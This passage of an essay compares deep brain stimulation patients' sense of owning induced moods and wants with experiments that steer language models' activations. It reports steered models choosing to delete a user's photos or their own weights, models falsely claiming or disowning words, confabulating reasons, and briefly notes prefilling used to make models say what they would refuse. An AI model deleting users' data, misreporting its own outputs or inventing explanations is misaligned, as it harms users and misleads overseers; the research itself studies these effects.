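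A patient receiving deep brain stimulation may be unable to tell from a good mood itself how much the stimulator contributed to it. A good mood has many ordinary causes, such as better sleep or a visit from a friend, and a person who has been depressed for years may have forgotten what a normal good mood is like. Patients undergoing brain mapping rarely have this problem, because an unexpected wish to roll the tongue is easy to notice.

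### How often personality changes

Ethicists have written many papers on whether DBS turns patients into different people. Gilbert and colleagues object that many of these papers assume the current must have caused any change after surgery. The change could also come from inserting the electrodes, a change in medication or the progress of the disease. In a later paper, Gilbert and two co-authors described the concern as a bubble that needed deflating.

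*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* replies that the bubble should be deflated but not burst. It cites de Haan's interviews as evidence that stimulation's effect on whether patients feel like themselves can vary even between patients with the same disorder and the same brain target. This seems right, but it concerns whether such changes happen, while much of Gilbert's criticism is about how common they are and what causes them.

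There is little evidence on how often deep brain stimulation changes patients' wants and moods. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 publications from the previous ten years. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two presented original quantitative data.

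Whether DBS changes personality also depends on how personality is defined. De Haan and colleagues discuss a broad definition that includes even changes in movement or sensation, by which DBS would change the personality of nearly every patient. Under a narrower definition, only a change in someone's core attitudes counts, and few of the OCD patients would have had a personality change.

Interviewing people before and after surgery avoids some of the problems with memory. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study in which researchers interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before DBS and nine months later. Personality changed, most noticeably when the disease had also progressed, and some patients seemed more like they had been before they became ill.

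The illness complicates even this comparison. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a caregiver interviewed before surgery described a woman who had once been independent, free-spirited and fiery but had become passive and no longer made decisions. If DBS had made her fiery again, that would have been a change from the month before surgery but a return to how she was ten years earlier.

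Hope can improve a patient's mood too. De Haan and colleagues describe a trial in which patients with severe depression had the operation and then received either real or sham stimulation for 16 weeks. Three of the 15 patients given real stimulation improved substantially, as did two of the 14 given sham stimulation. A patient who feels better after the operation may therefore credit the stimulation with an improvement it didn't cause. Another trial, with 16 patients, did find a difference between active and sham stimulation.

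DBS can clearly change what some people want and how they behave, since some of these changes come and go with the stimulator's settings. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people this affects.

### How patients find out

Twelve of the 18 people in de Haan and colleagues' study had wondered which of their changes were side effects and which were really them. Most commonly, they compared themselves with how they had been before OCD, as nine of them did. This was difficult for those who had become ill as children. Adrian, the Johnny Cash fan, had been ill since he was 13, so he compared himself with his father. When he noticed himself doing things his father used to do, he took this as a sign that his natural self was emerging. Another participant thought a change was hers if she felt good about it.

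Patients can use these methods to judge whether a change fits their idea of themselves, but not what caused it. Adrian may be right that he resembles his father, yet the stimulation could still be the cause.

Timing is better evidence of an urge's cause. One of the Australian patients, Patient 07, suddenly set off on foot to reach her husband, a walk that would have taken days. Her doctors were adjusting her stimulator at the time. "I knew [DBS] had been turned up that day," she told Gilbert and colleagues, whereas drugs, she said, creep up on you. She attributed the urge correctly because she knew about the adjustment, but she said she could do nothing about it even so.

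Patients can use the same knowledge to predict their behaviour. De Haan et al. describe a man with OCD who became very outspoken at certain stimulation settings. After an adjustment, he warned his colleagues that he might be "a bit witty" and couldn't help it.

People don't always notice a sudden change in themselves. A few minutes after Adrian's stimulator was switched on, someone asked him whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He hadn't until he thought about it, but then he agreed at once. His liking for Johnny Cash appeared months after the operation, when there had been no recent adjustment to the stimulator to make him suspicious.

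Relatives often notice changes that patients miss. In the Amsterdam study, partners or family members were often the first to see that a participant had stopped checking the windows or washing their hands. Some participants learned from others that they had become aggressive, mainly in traffic. In a study of 40 patients with Parkinson's disease that de Haan and colleagues cite, relatives described the patients as less thoughtful and more impulsive after surgery, but the patients did not report this.

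One possible reason is that DBS affects the judgement patients would need to notice the change. Many of the people with OCD became more carefree in general, including about how they had changed. De Haan and colleagues compare this to being drunk, when people are unlikely to see their own state as a problem.

Relatives have their own interests and may never have known the patient without the illness. Adrian thought he had become the man he was meant to be. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but he talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he annoyed people. "This is not the man I married," she said. His behaviour had probably changed, but that doesn't establish which of them was right about who he really was.

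Changing the stimulation settings tests the cause more directly. The woman who felt as if someone else had her sexual desire discussed it with her therapist, who found a better setting. "Now it's me again," she said. The adjustment gave her good evidence that the current was involved, but the test was not blind, because she knew the therapist had changed something.

Switching the stimulator off without the patient's knowledge would be a stronger test, and this sometimes happens by accident. One of Gilbert's patients accidentally turned off his device and noticed only a few hours later, because he had trouble typing and not because he felt different. Mr. B. also seems to have returned to the Rolling Stones without thinking about it. Both men could have worked out from their behaviour that something was different, just as an observer could.

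Turning off the stimulator does not always show whether a want comes from DBS. If the want disappears, it probably depends on the current, directly or through mood and symptoms. But Gilbert and colleagues note that long-term stimulation may change the connections between nerve cells, so its effects could persist after the current stops. A want that remains could therefore be the patient's own or the result of months of stimulation.

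Newer devices may make timing less useful to patients for recognising the effects of stimulation. Adaptive DBS measures brain activity and adjusts the current automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration approved such a system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, describes an adaptive system for one patient with severe depression. The system detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms and responded with six seconds of current, which she couldn't feel. Her score on a depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days.

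A device like this delivers current when the patient's symptoms are getting worse, without anyone turning up the voltage at an appointment. An improvement caused by the device could therefore look like a low mood passing on its own. She would have to check the device's records to find out which it was on a particular afternoon.

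## Why an induced act or want is taken as one's own

Penfield's patients disowned the movements his electrode caused, while Mr. B. treated his taste for Johnny Cash as his own. One possible reason is that people accept an act as their own if a fitting thought or intention came before it, and otherwise look for another cause. This is hard to test in patients, because the current that causes a movement may also change the state that precedes it. In a language model, researchers can alter the earlier state without changing the output.

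### A word put in the model's mouth

People who use a language model through its programming interface can often write the start of its reply, and the model continues as if it had produced those words. Developers call this prefilling, and Lindsey used it to put single words into Claude's replies. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". Then he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. It usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

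He then repeated the conversation, adding the bread vector to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply. The model claimed more often that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. In the bread example, the model seemed to find its reason bizarre and backed away from it. In another conversation, where the invented reason was more plausible, the model stated it confidently.

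Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs and used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether each answer called the word an accident. Answers that claimed the word as intended and then backtracked did not count as calling it an accident, so the measure somewhat overstates how firmly the model claimed the word as its own.

Any injection might disturb the model enough to make it accept an odd word. To check this, Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word while the model read the sentence. The matching vector reduced the apologies more than the unrelated one did, so the content of the injection mattered. Timing also mattered, because the model still called the word an accident when he injected the bread vector only during the follow-up question. Having bread active in its processing at that point was not enough to make it accept the word.

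The injection worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers. Injecting at the layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for detecting injected thoughts, had no such effect. Detecting injected thoughts and judging whether an output was intended therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms. A model could become good at the first while its reports of what it intended remain easy to manipulate. The role of content also differs from what Lederman and Mahowald found for detection in open models, which often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

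It is less clear that the model consults anything like an intention. It might look back at a word it was already preparing to say, or it might reread the sentence and work out what it would have said. The bread vector could affect either process by making an unrelated sentence seem related to bread. Lindsey accepts that there are possibilities between these two. He also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten what it read. But a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong things.

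### Changing the earlier state afterwards

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, altered the earlier state after the model had answered. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and told it to report afterwards whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When it had chosen the food itself, it correctly reported no prefill.

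The researchers then replaced the model's stored intermediate results for the open request with those from a request to describe haggis. The model's answer did not change, but the model now reported that someone had prefilled the answer. The researchers produced this error in all eight subject areas they tried, though not with every timing of the replacement.

They could also make the model accept words it had not chosen as its own. They started its answer to the open request with "Haggis is", and did the same with other topics. In the five subject areas where the model reliably noticed such prefills, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that its answer had been prefilled. After they swapped in the results from the matching request, that probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

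G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored while it read the request. But the activations they replaced contain information about the request as well as any intention. If the stored activations indicate that the user asked about haggis, an answer about pizza looks wrong whatever the model intended. The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on earlier activations, but it doesn't separate what the model planned to say from what it took the user to be asking.

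Even when nobody asks who wrote a text, the model predicts the next word more confidently after its own writing than after other models' writing. This confidence is affected by an internal signal that tracks how surprising each word is. But the model's answer about whether it wrote the text doesn't seem to depend on that signal. The answer stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of their change that involved surprise and confidence, while the rest of the change reversed it.

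### Predicting one's own movements

Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed a similar check in people, known as the comparator account. On this account, the brain uses a copy of the command it sends to the muscles to predict the feedback from the body, then compares that prediction with the actual feedback. If they match, the movement feels like the person's own, and if they don't, it may feel as if something else caused it. Desmurget's idea of a simulated movement checked against feedback from the body is one version of this account. According to *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, the parietal cortex makes the prediction and so creates a sense of ownership over the movement.

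The account explains Penfield's patients fairly well. Current in the motor cortex acts near the last stage before the muscles, so the hand moves without the usual preparation and the feedback matches no prediction. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) contrasts this with the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, which help prepare movements. Stimulation there can produce movements that patients identify as their own. This suggests that the site of stimulation affects whether patients feel a movement is theirs, though surgeons have not always asked about ownership in the same way.

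In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado describes a patient whose evoked movement conflicted with his intention. The current closed the man's right hand into a fist, and he knew the movement was involuntary. When Delgado warned him the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight, he could not. "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. Delgado says he stimulated the parietal cortex, where stimulation never made Desmurget's patients move, but he uses that name for a region that includes the main motor area.

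Desmurget's patients are harder to explain because some of them believed they had moved when their muscles had been inactive. If the brain had simply compared a predicted movement with feedback from the body, they should have realized from the lack of feedback that they had not moved. Supporters of the account could reply that a strong enough prediction outweighs missing feedback, but then a match between prediction and feedback is not always necessary.

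*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025), a study of one paralysed man, may be the closest human equivalent to Lindsey's experiment. An implant in the man's motor cortex detected when he tried to close his hand, and electrodes on his arm then made the muscles contract. The researchers could therefore close his hand when he had not intended to close it, or leave it still when he had. He watched a clock and reported when each event seemed to happen.

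On average, he placed intended movements 526 milliseconds before they occurred, and unintended ones 355 milliseconds before. The prior intention seemed to shift the perceived time of the movement closer to that of the intention. Psychologists have found a similar effect between actions and their results, and often use it as an indirect measure of agency, the sense of controlling one's actions. But the man reported only times, not whether a movement felt like his, and Bonicalzi and Haggard warn that such measures can differ from what people say about their own control.

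They also distinguish a feeling of agency, a basic signal that may not reach consciousness, from a judgement of agency, which is a belief about who caused something. The comparator account mainly concerns the feeling. A patient who tells a surgeon "you did that" is making a judgement, which can rest partly on knowing that the surgeon is holding an electrode to his brain. Llama's confidence in its own text differs from its verdict about prefilling in a similar way, although nothing suggests that the model's confidence feels like anything.

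### Looking for slippers

Another of Delgado's patients considered movements caused by the current to be spontaneous. The electrode was in the front part of the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres deep in the brain. When Delgado turned on the current, the patient's head turned and the body moved slowly to one side, as though the patient were searching for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days, with similar results. The patient always had an explanation for the movements. When asked, "What are you doing?", the patient gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers" and "I heard a noise."

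It isn't clear that the patient was making up the reasons, though this looks much like Claude explaining why it said "bread". Delgado could not tell whether the patient was justifying a movement or the current had produced a hallucination that made the patient look around. If the current made the patient hear a noise, "I heard a noise" was an accurate report of why the head turned, even though there was no noise in the room. The varied answers count somewhat against one repeated hallucination, but the current might also have produced a general urge to search, for which the patient found a new object each time.

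The question "What are you doing?" may also have encouraged the patient to take the movements as their own, because it presupposes that the person is doing something and invites a reason. Lindsey offered the model "an accident" as a possible answer, but Delgado's account does not mention anyone asking this patient whether the electrode could have caused the movements.

Psychologists have much better evidence that people invent reasons for ordinary choices. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they pointed to differences in the stockings that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour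 using general ideas about causes. People mention quality rather than position because quality is a plausible reason to choose stockings.

People may not notice that the choice they are explaining isn't the one they made. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness.

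Wu found a similar effect with text. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice, but in four trials each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One person praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Some participants who did not report the swap gave reasons that fitted the answer they had first chosen, so they had retained some trace of their original choice.

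These results suggest that people check for more than a prior state. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people feel they caused an act if they thought about it beforehand and know of no other cause, according to Harvard University's *Conscious Will and Apparent Mental Causation*. Their theory also requires the thought to fit the act. Lindsey's controls happen to test two of these conditions. An unrelated word does not fit the output, and a vector injected during the follow-up question comes too late. Penfield's patients knew of another cause, which may be why they named him. *Mind's Best Trick* points out that a cause people don't perceive may leave their experience of will unchanged.

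### Where the parallel fails

By default, Claude usually disowned the inserted word, while people in the choice experiments usually accepted the swapped face or text. But "bread" was an absurd response to an unrelated sentence, whereas the swapped faces and texts were alternatives that the participants had just considered. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Claude is better at recognising its own choices.

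Wu also tried a version of choice blindness on 15 language models. Each model chose between two answers and was then calmly told that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. But unlike the human participants, the models could look up their original choice in the conversation. When Wu let the models state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu takes this as evidence that models match text and do not monitor themselves. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1's result, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still rejected nearly every false claim.

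Lindsey's experiment is more informative about ownership than Delgado's case because the visible conversation is the same whether or not he injects the vector, so any difference in the answers must come from the activations. Nobody induced the movement in Delgado's patient and separately changed the patient's earlier intention, so that case can't show that the patient compared the movement with any prior state.

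Training may also partly explain why Claude readily disowns strange words. Users sometimes prefill replies to get a model to say things it would normally refuse to, and Lindsey notes that developers train models to resist this. People have no such training against electrodes, though they have a lifetime of experience with intended and unintended movements.

The largest difference is that people don't normally intend to want something before they want it, whereas a movement follows a command and a word may follow a plan to say it. If a want needed a matching prior intention to count as one's own, people would disown nearly everything they wanted. They must rely on something else, probably whether the want fits their mood, their history and what is happening around them. For example, Mr. B. came to like Johnny Cash after hearing him on the radio, which is how people often come to like a singer.

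### Wanting a want

When patients call a want their own, they may mean that it seems to come from them or that they approve of having it. Either can be true without the other. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but also wants to resist it, and wants the resistance to win. Frankfurt argued that this addict identifies with the wish to resist, so the craving moves him like an outside force. Another addict may be glad of an equally strong craving and identify with it, even if it has the same physical cause.

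The woman who stimulated her own thalamus seems to have alternated between these positions, rejecting her desire for the current when she begged her relatives for help and endorsing it when she demanded the device back. She knew throughout that the electrode caused the sensations, so knowing their source did not determine whether she wanted them.

Frankfurt later held that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire. A common objection is that somebody could induce the approval together with the desire. This is a practical concern with brain stimulation, because a patient who becomes hypomanic may enjoy the state and want it to last, and the enjoyment could be part of the hypomania. Frankfurt's view might still be right about which desires a person should take responsibility for, but a person's approval of a desire is poor evidence of what caused it.

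Psychiatrists call a thought or want ego-syntonic if it fits a person's values and idea of themselves, and ego-dystonic if it conflicts with them. Obsessions are usually ego-dystonic. A gentle parent may be horrified by a recurring thought of harming their baby, yet still recognise it as a product of their own mind. In thought insertion, a symptom that can occur in schizophrenia, a person instead believes that some of the thoughts in their mind belong to someone else, even though those thoughts may be quite harmless.

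The British psychologist Chris Frith suggested that thought insertion results from a failure of the kind of check that the comparator account describes for movements. But most ordinary thoughts also arrive without anyone intending to think them. A tune or a memory can come to mind unexpectedly without seeming to belong to someone else, so a missing intention can't be enough to produce thought insertion.

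### Four combinations

The cause of a state and whether someone takes it as their own can vary independently, giving four combinations. In the table, "disowned" covers both kinds of alienness: denying that one is the source of the state and rejecting its content.

| | Taken as one's own | Disowned |
|---|---|---|
| **Induced** | Person: Mr. B.'s liking for Johnny Cash, which lapsed when his stimulators were off. Model: Claude says it meant the word "bread" after an earlier injection of the bread vector. | Person: a patient's increased sexual desire under DBS, which felt as if someone next to her had it. Model: Claude reports an injected thought and names it. |
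| **Endogenous** | Person: an ordinary wish for lunch. Model: Llama chooses a food and reports that nobody prefilled its answer. | Person: an obsession, or a thought that someone with schizophrenia attributes to another person. Model: a model claims an injected thought when there was no injection. |

The human examples are mostly wants and thoughts, while the model examples are words and topics. Lindsey asked only whether the model had meant to say "bread", so a model that answered yes was not endorsing a motive.

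The false positive is the weakest match in the table. Someone with an obsession has the thought, whereas a model that reports an injected elephant may have had nothing about elephants active before it answered. It may only be giving the kind of answer that fits the question. Llama's false report that someone prefilled its answer is closer in one respect, because Llama had produced that answer itself, but the researchers caused the error by changing its stored results.

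Models also do this when their activations haven't been altered. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models sometimes deny having written their own earlier turns, and that some claim successes more readily than failures. Bonicalzi and Haggard cite evidence that people similarly claim actions that turned out well and disown those that turned out badly.

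People can also disown their own movements. People with Tourette's syndrome often experience their tics as compelled or unwilled, although the tics involve brain circuits that normally produce voluntary actions. *Précis of The illusion of conscious will* (Wegner, 2004) gives examples from people without any disorder. Ouija board users, for instance, move the pointer themselves but may feel that something else is moving it.

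An induced state can therefore fail to feel alien, as Mr. B.'s taste in music did, and some states that no one induced, such as obsessions, do feel alien. The feeling could still be useful evidence that a want was induced if induced wants feel alien more often than other wants. These cases can't establish how often either kind feels alien, because clinicians tend to publish the unusual ones.

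## Steering that changes what a model prefers

Claude's claim to have meant "bread" was about a word, and Lindsey mostly injected topics, leaving preferences and propensities to later experiments. By 2026, researchers had steered models with vectors made from text about emotions, moods and pain, and had looked at what the models then chose. A model's choice can show that steering has induced a preference, whether or not the model can report it.

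### More attractive activities

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, because these probably reflect something other than emotion.

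To measure preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and made the model choose between every pair, showing each pair in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players by who beats whom. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

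The researchers then added an emotion vector, half as long as a typical activation, while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an alternative would win about 77% of them under "blissful" and 15% under "hostile". Across the 35 emotions tested, a vector's effect correlated strongly with how much the emotion was already associated with liked or disliked activities (r = 0.85).

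These are induced preferences, at least as the model stated them. The model only answered A or B and never carried out the activity. The vector was also active while the model read the options, so the experiment can't show whether an induced state still affects choices after the steering ends.

### Two zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, switched the steering off before the model chose. Valence is how good or bad a state is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write first-person passages about four pleasant states (contentment, relief, serenity and absorption in a task) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They then subtracted the average activations for the unpleasant passages from those for the pleasant ones. Adding the resulting vector pushes a model toward the pleasant states, and subtracting it pushes toward the unpleasant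 ones.

In each session, the model visits two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit, it writes a few sentences about its present experience. The researchers steer the model only during its visits to one of the zones. They then turn the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

In one session with negative steering, OLMo-2-32B, an older OLMo model, described one zone as "downright terrifying", with a silence that seemed to crush its chest. It described the other zone as lively and enchanting, and chose that one. The descriptions alone could explain this choice, because such transcripts shifted the model's preference even when Berg and Kaiser ran them through it again without steering.

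They therefore designed a version in which the words could not make a difference. The model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished text again and added the vector only during the turns about one zone. The text was the same at every dose, and only the intermediate results stored for those turns, called the KV cache, differed.

They measured the preference as a margin between the probabilities of the two names:

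m = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

In one session, OLMo's margin in favour of the steered zone was 1.78 without steering (odds of about 6 to 1) and 3.53 at the full positive dose (about 34 to 1). The model named the same zone in both cases, so the vector strengthened an existing preference. Over 160 sessions, the margin rose steadily with the dose, while random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

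The hidden effect was robust in five of the seven open models that Berg and Kaiser tested. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

Steering might simply make a model more likely to name the zone where it happened. To check this, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so positive steering made the model less likely to name the steered zone. When they combined the two questions, the valence vector had a larger effect in all seven models than any of 24 random vectors. But in Qwen3-32B the whole effect came from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma it shrank at the largest doses.

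The vector also doesn't seem to work by corrupting the model's stored information about a zone. Most of the models could still reproduce their descriptions accurately after steering, although Gemma and Mistral-Small-24B got worse at high doses. Vectors for other contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor or fast versus slow, had smaller effects on the choice in the five models.

The valence vector contains nothing about Zone K7, and Mr. B.'s current contained nothing about Johnny Cash, so in both cases a more general change may have become attached to whatever was present at the time. But Mr. B. went back to the Rolling Stones when his stimulators were off, whereas the model's preference outlasted the steering because the model still used the results it had stored. Berg and Kaiser did not ask the models whether anything had influenced their choices, and the transcript would have given the models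 no clue.

The tendency to choose by valence seems to come mostly from training after pretraining. Berg and Kaiser compared copies of OLMo-2-32B from successive training stages and found only a small effect in the base model. The effect grew somewhat after supervised fine-tuning and came close to its final size after preference training (DPO). The valence vector barely changed between stages, so the base model could already represent the difference between pleasant and unpleasant states.

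### Someone else's visit

A person may avoid a room because they remember feeling miserable there. The model's preference could work the same way, or the steering could just make the zone seem like a bad place. To distinguish these possibilities, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a character called Maya visited the zones. They steered the model during the passages about her, then asked which zone the model itself would choose.

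Steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other wordings of the final question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, but steering the model's own visits did not consistently have a larger effect in any of the three models.

A second test put both visitors in the same conversation, and this time steering the model's own visits affected its choice more than steering Maya's did. Steering Maya's visits had 88% as much effect as steering the model's own for OLMo, and 80% as much for Qwen. Predictions of Maya's choice depended more on Maya's visits than on the model's own. However, when Berg and Kaiser asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone, steering shifted the predictions of Sam's choice at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

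Sam has no reason to prefer either zone, so a model that expects him to share its preference is probably treating one zone as better for everyone. Berg and Kaiser reach much the same conclusion. They compare the effect to animals coming to prefer a place where they were in a good state, but note that in the models, a visit by someone else has the same effect.

This considerably weakens the case that the models act on their own state. The steering still induces a preference, because the preference appears only with the vector. But the effect resembles that of a fake restaurant review, which makes a person want to eat at the restaurant and expect Sam to want to as well, regardless of how they felt while reading it.

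Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors in Claude follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. The vectors do not by themselves track any one character's feelings over time, including those of the assistant the model is playing.

### Clearing the adjustment

Berg and Kaiser also let OLMo-2-32B control the steering. They told the model it was in a technical configuration session and that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, but not what the adjustment did. After two turns under steering, they gave it three tools. One applied the adjustment to its next response at a strength of its choice, one cleared any adjustment from its next response, and one only recorded a status note. Over eight rounds, they asked the model how things were going. From the second round on, the steering was active unless the model had used a tool to change it.

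The model cleared negative steering on about 35% of the turns when it was active at full dose, and on about 21% at half dose. It cleared positive steering on only 4% to 5% of turns and random vectors on about 7%, so it did not remove all disturbances equally often.

The model seldom chose the positive vector. It used the first tool at the first opportunity, at any strength, in 13.5% of conversations after exposure to the full positive dose and in 10% of conversations where the researchers had not steered it beforehand. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The model's behavior did not resemble the constant button-pressing of Heath's patient.

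In one transcript, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and could not say how the session was going for it, but it cleared the negative vector in the same reply. In another transcript, it gave itself a half dose of positive steering and then reported "a slight sharpening of my analytical capabilities". That could describe absorption in a task, one of the four pleasant states used to build the vector, but an assistant might also say something like it about any adjustment during a configuration session.

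The tool experiment is weaker evidence than the zones. Berg and Kaiser ran it on one model and did not separate the adjustment's hidden effect from the effect of the model's own text, so the model could have cleared the adjustment after reading its gloomy replies. The replies in the published transcript aren't gloomy, but it covers only one conversation.

The negative vector was also active while the model wrote the reply that contained the tool call. Some of the passages used to make that vector describe frustrations such as a login page that keeps reloading. The vector might therefore make a word like "reset" more likely, whatever the tool did. Random vectors don't control for this. A better control would be a tool with the same name that did something unrelated.

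### Pain without relief

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain specifically and found one in all 25 open models they examined. They took the activations for sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and subtracted those for sentences about fear, other negative emotions, unfortunate events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts.

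The pain direction seems more closely tied to the model's own situation than Berg and Kaiser's valence vector. In every model, it was more active in conversations where a user mistreated the model than in those where the user was suffering. A user's migraine or broken arm activated it less than casual chat did. Tagliabue and colleagues warn that they measured this just before the model replied, so the direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next.

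In the behavioural tests, three Qwen 2.5 models chose between two buttons. The models were first fine-tuned to stop them from denying that they had inner states. Before fine-tuning, the 32B model said it had no feelings in answer to all eight questions about its state, and afterwards it said so in none of eight. Since 1,684 training examples were enough to remove this denial, we can learn little from it about what is going on in the model. The same probably applies to OLMo's denial in the tool experiment.

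The table shows how often the 32B model chose the first option under different vectors of the same length.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
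| End the conversation, or continue | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so deleting them would destroy it. The steered model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, so it had not become generally incompetent.

These choices may not reflect a real preference for harm, though they look like one, as did Ferrara's similar result with the photographs and the lamp. Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. Under pain steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. A model that really preferred the harmful button should name a different button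 for each question.

The researchers therefore don't claim that the vector makes the model prefer harm. For the same reason, Ferrara's result looks less like an induced preference. Berg and Kaiser's "avoid" question is a similar test, and their zone effect passed it.

People and animals in pain usually try to make it stop. The first version of *The Pain Axis*, from September 2026, claimed in its title that models act to relieve the harm, but the current version drops the claim. Given a choice between relieving its pain without giving anything up and using a switch connected to nothing, the steered 32B model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-32B with Berg and Kaiser's tools, and it cleared the pain vector on 2% to 5% of turns and random vectors on 7% to 9%.

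Llama 3.1 8B, given the same tools, never cleared the vector in about 1,400 turns under pain steering, though in one of those turns it described the imposed state as "a crushing, oppressive force that threatens to consume me". OLMo, by contrast, cleared a negative vector while denying that it had experiences. The two cases involve different models and vectors, and Llama may just be unlikely to use such a tool. Still, they are a good reason not to infer a model's motives from how it describes its state.

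Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pain vector may correspond to the passive suffering seen in animals that have learned they can't escape and no longer use an exit when there is one. This would explain the lack of interest in relief, but so would a vector that merely disrupts decisions. Most choices were close to normal when the vector was applied at half the strength, but at one and a half times the strength they depended on which button came first in the prompt.

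Injecting the direction also had effects that its ordinary activity did not. The direction becomes active without injection when a user insults or gaslights the model. In 560 trials across 140 such conversations, with no vector added, the fine-tuned model never chose to delete the photographs. The injection may have been stronger than any activity that arises in conversation, or it may have disturbed the model in some other way.

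### Motives that models report

Training can also give a model a preference, and researchers can check the model's description of it against what they trained. Berg and Kaiser cite a 2025 paper by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, *Self-Interpretability*, which found that models could report quantitative features of decision processes they had been trained on, and that further training improved these reports. This is evidence that a model can identify an induced preference, but a model could know how it makes decisions without knowing that training is the reason.

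Other researchers have asked models about motives that nobody deliberately gave them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining code tended to get high ratings, while counting from one to a billion got low ones. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question (average correlation 0.88).

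In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models two tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. A model was more likely to choose the higher-rated task when the difference between the two ratings was larger. When a model chose the same task both times, that task's rating was about 12 points higher on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

These reports predict choices, but they may not depend on access to a motive. Anyone who knew what language models are usually good at could guess that they would rather explain code than count to a billion. A model could use the same general knowledge for both its rating and its choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought people also use general knowledge to explain their own behaviour.

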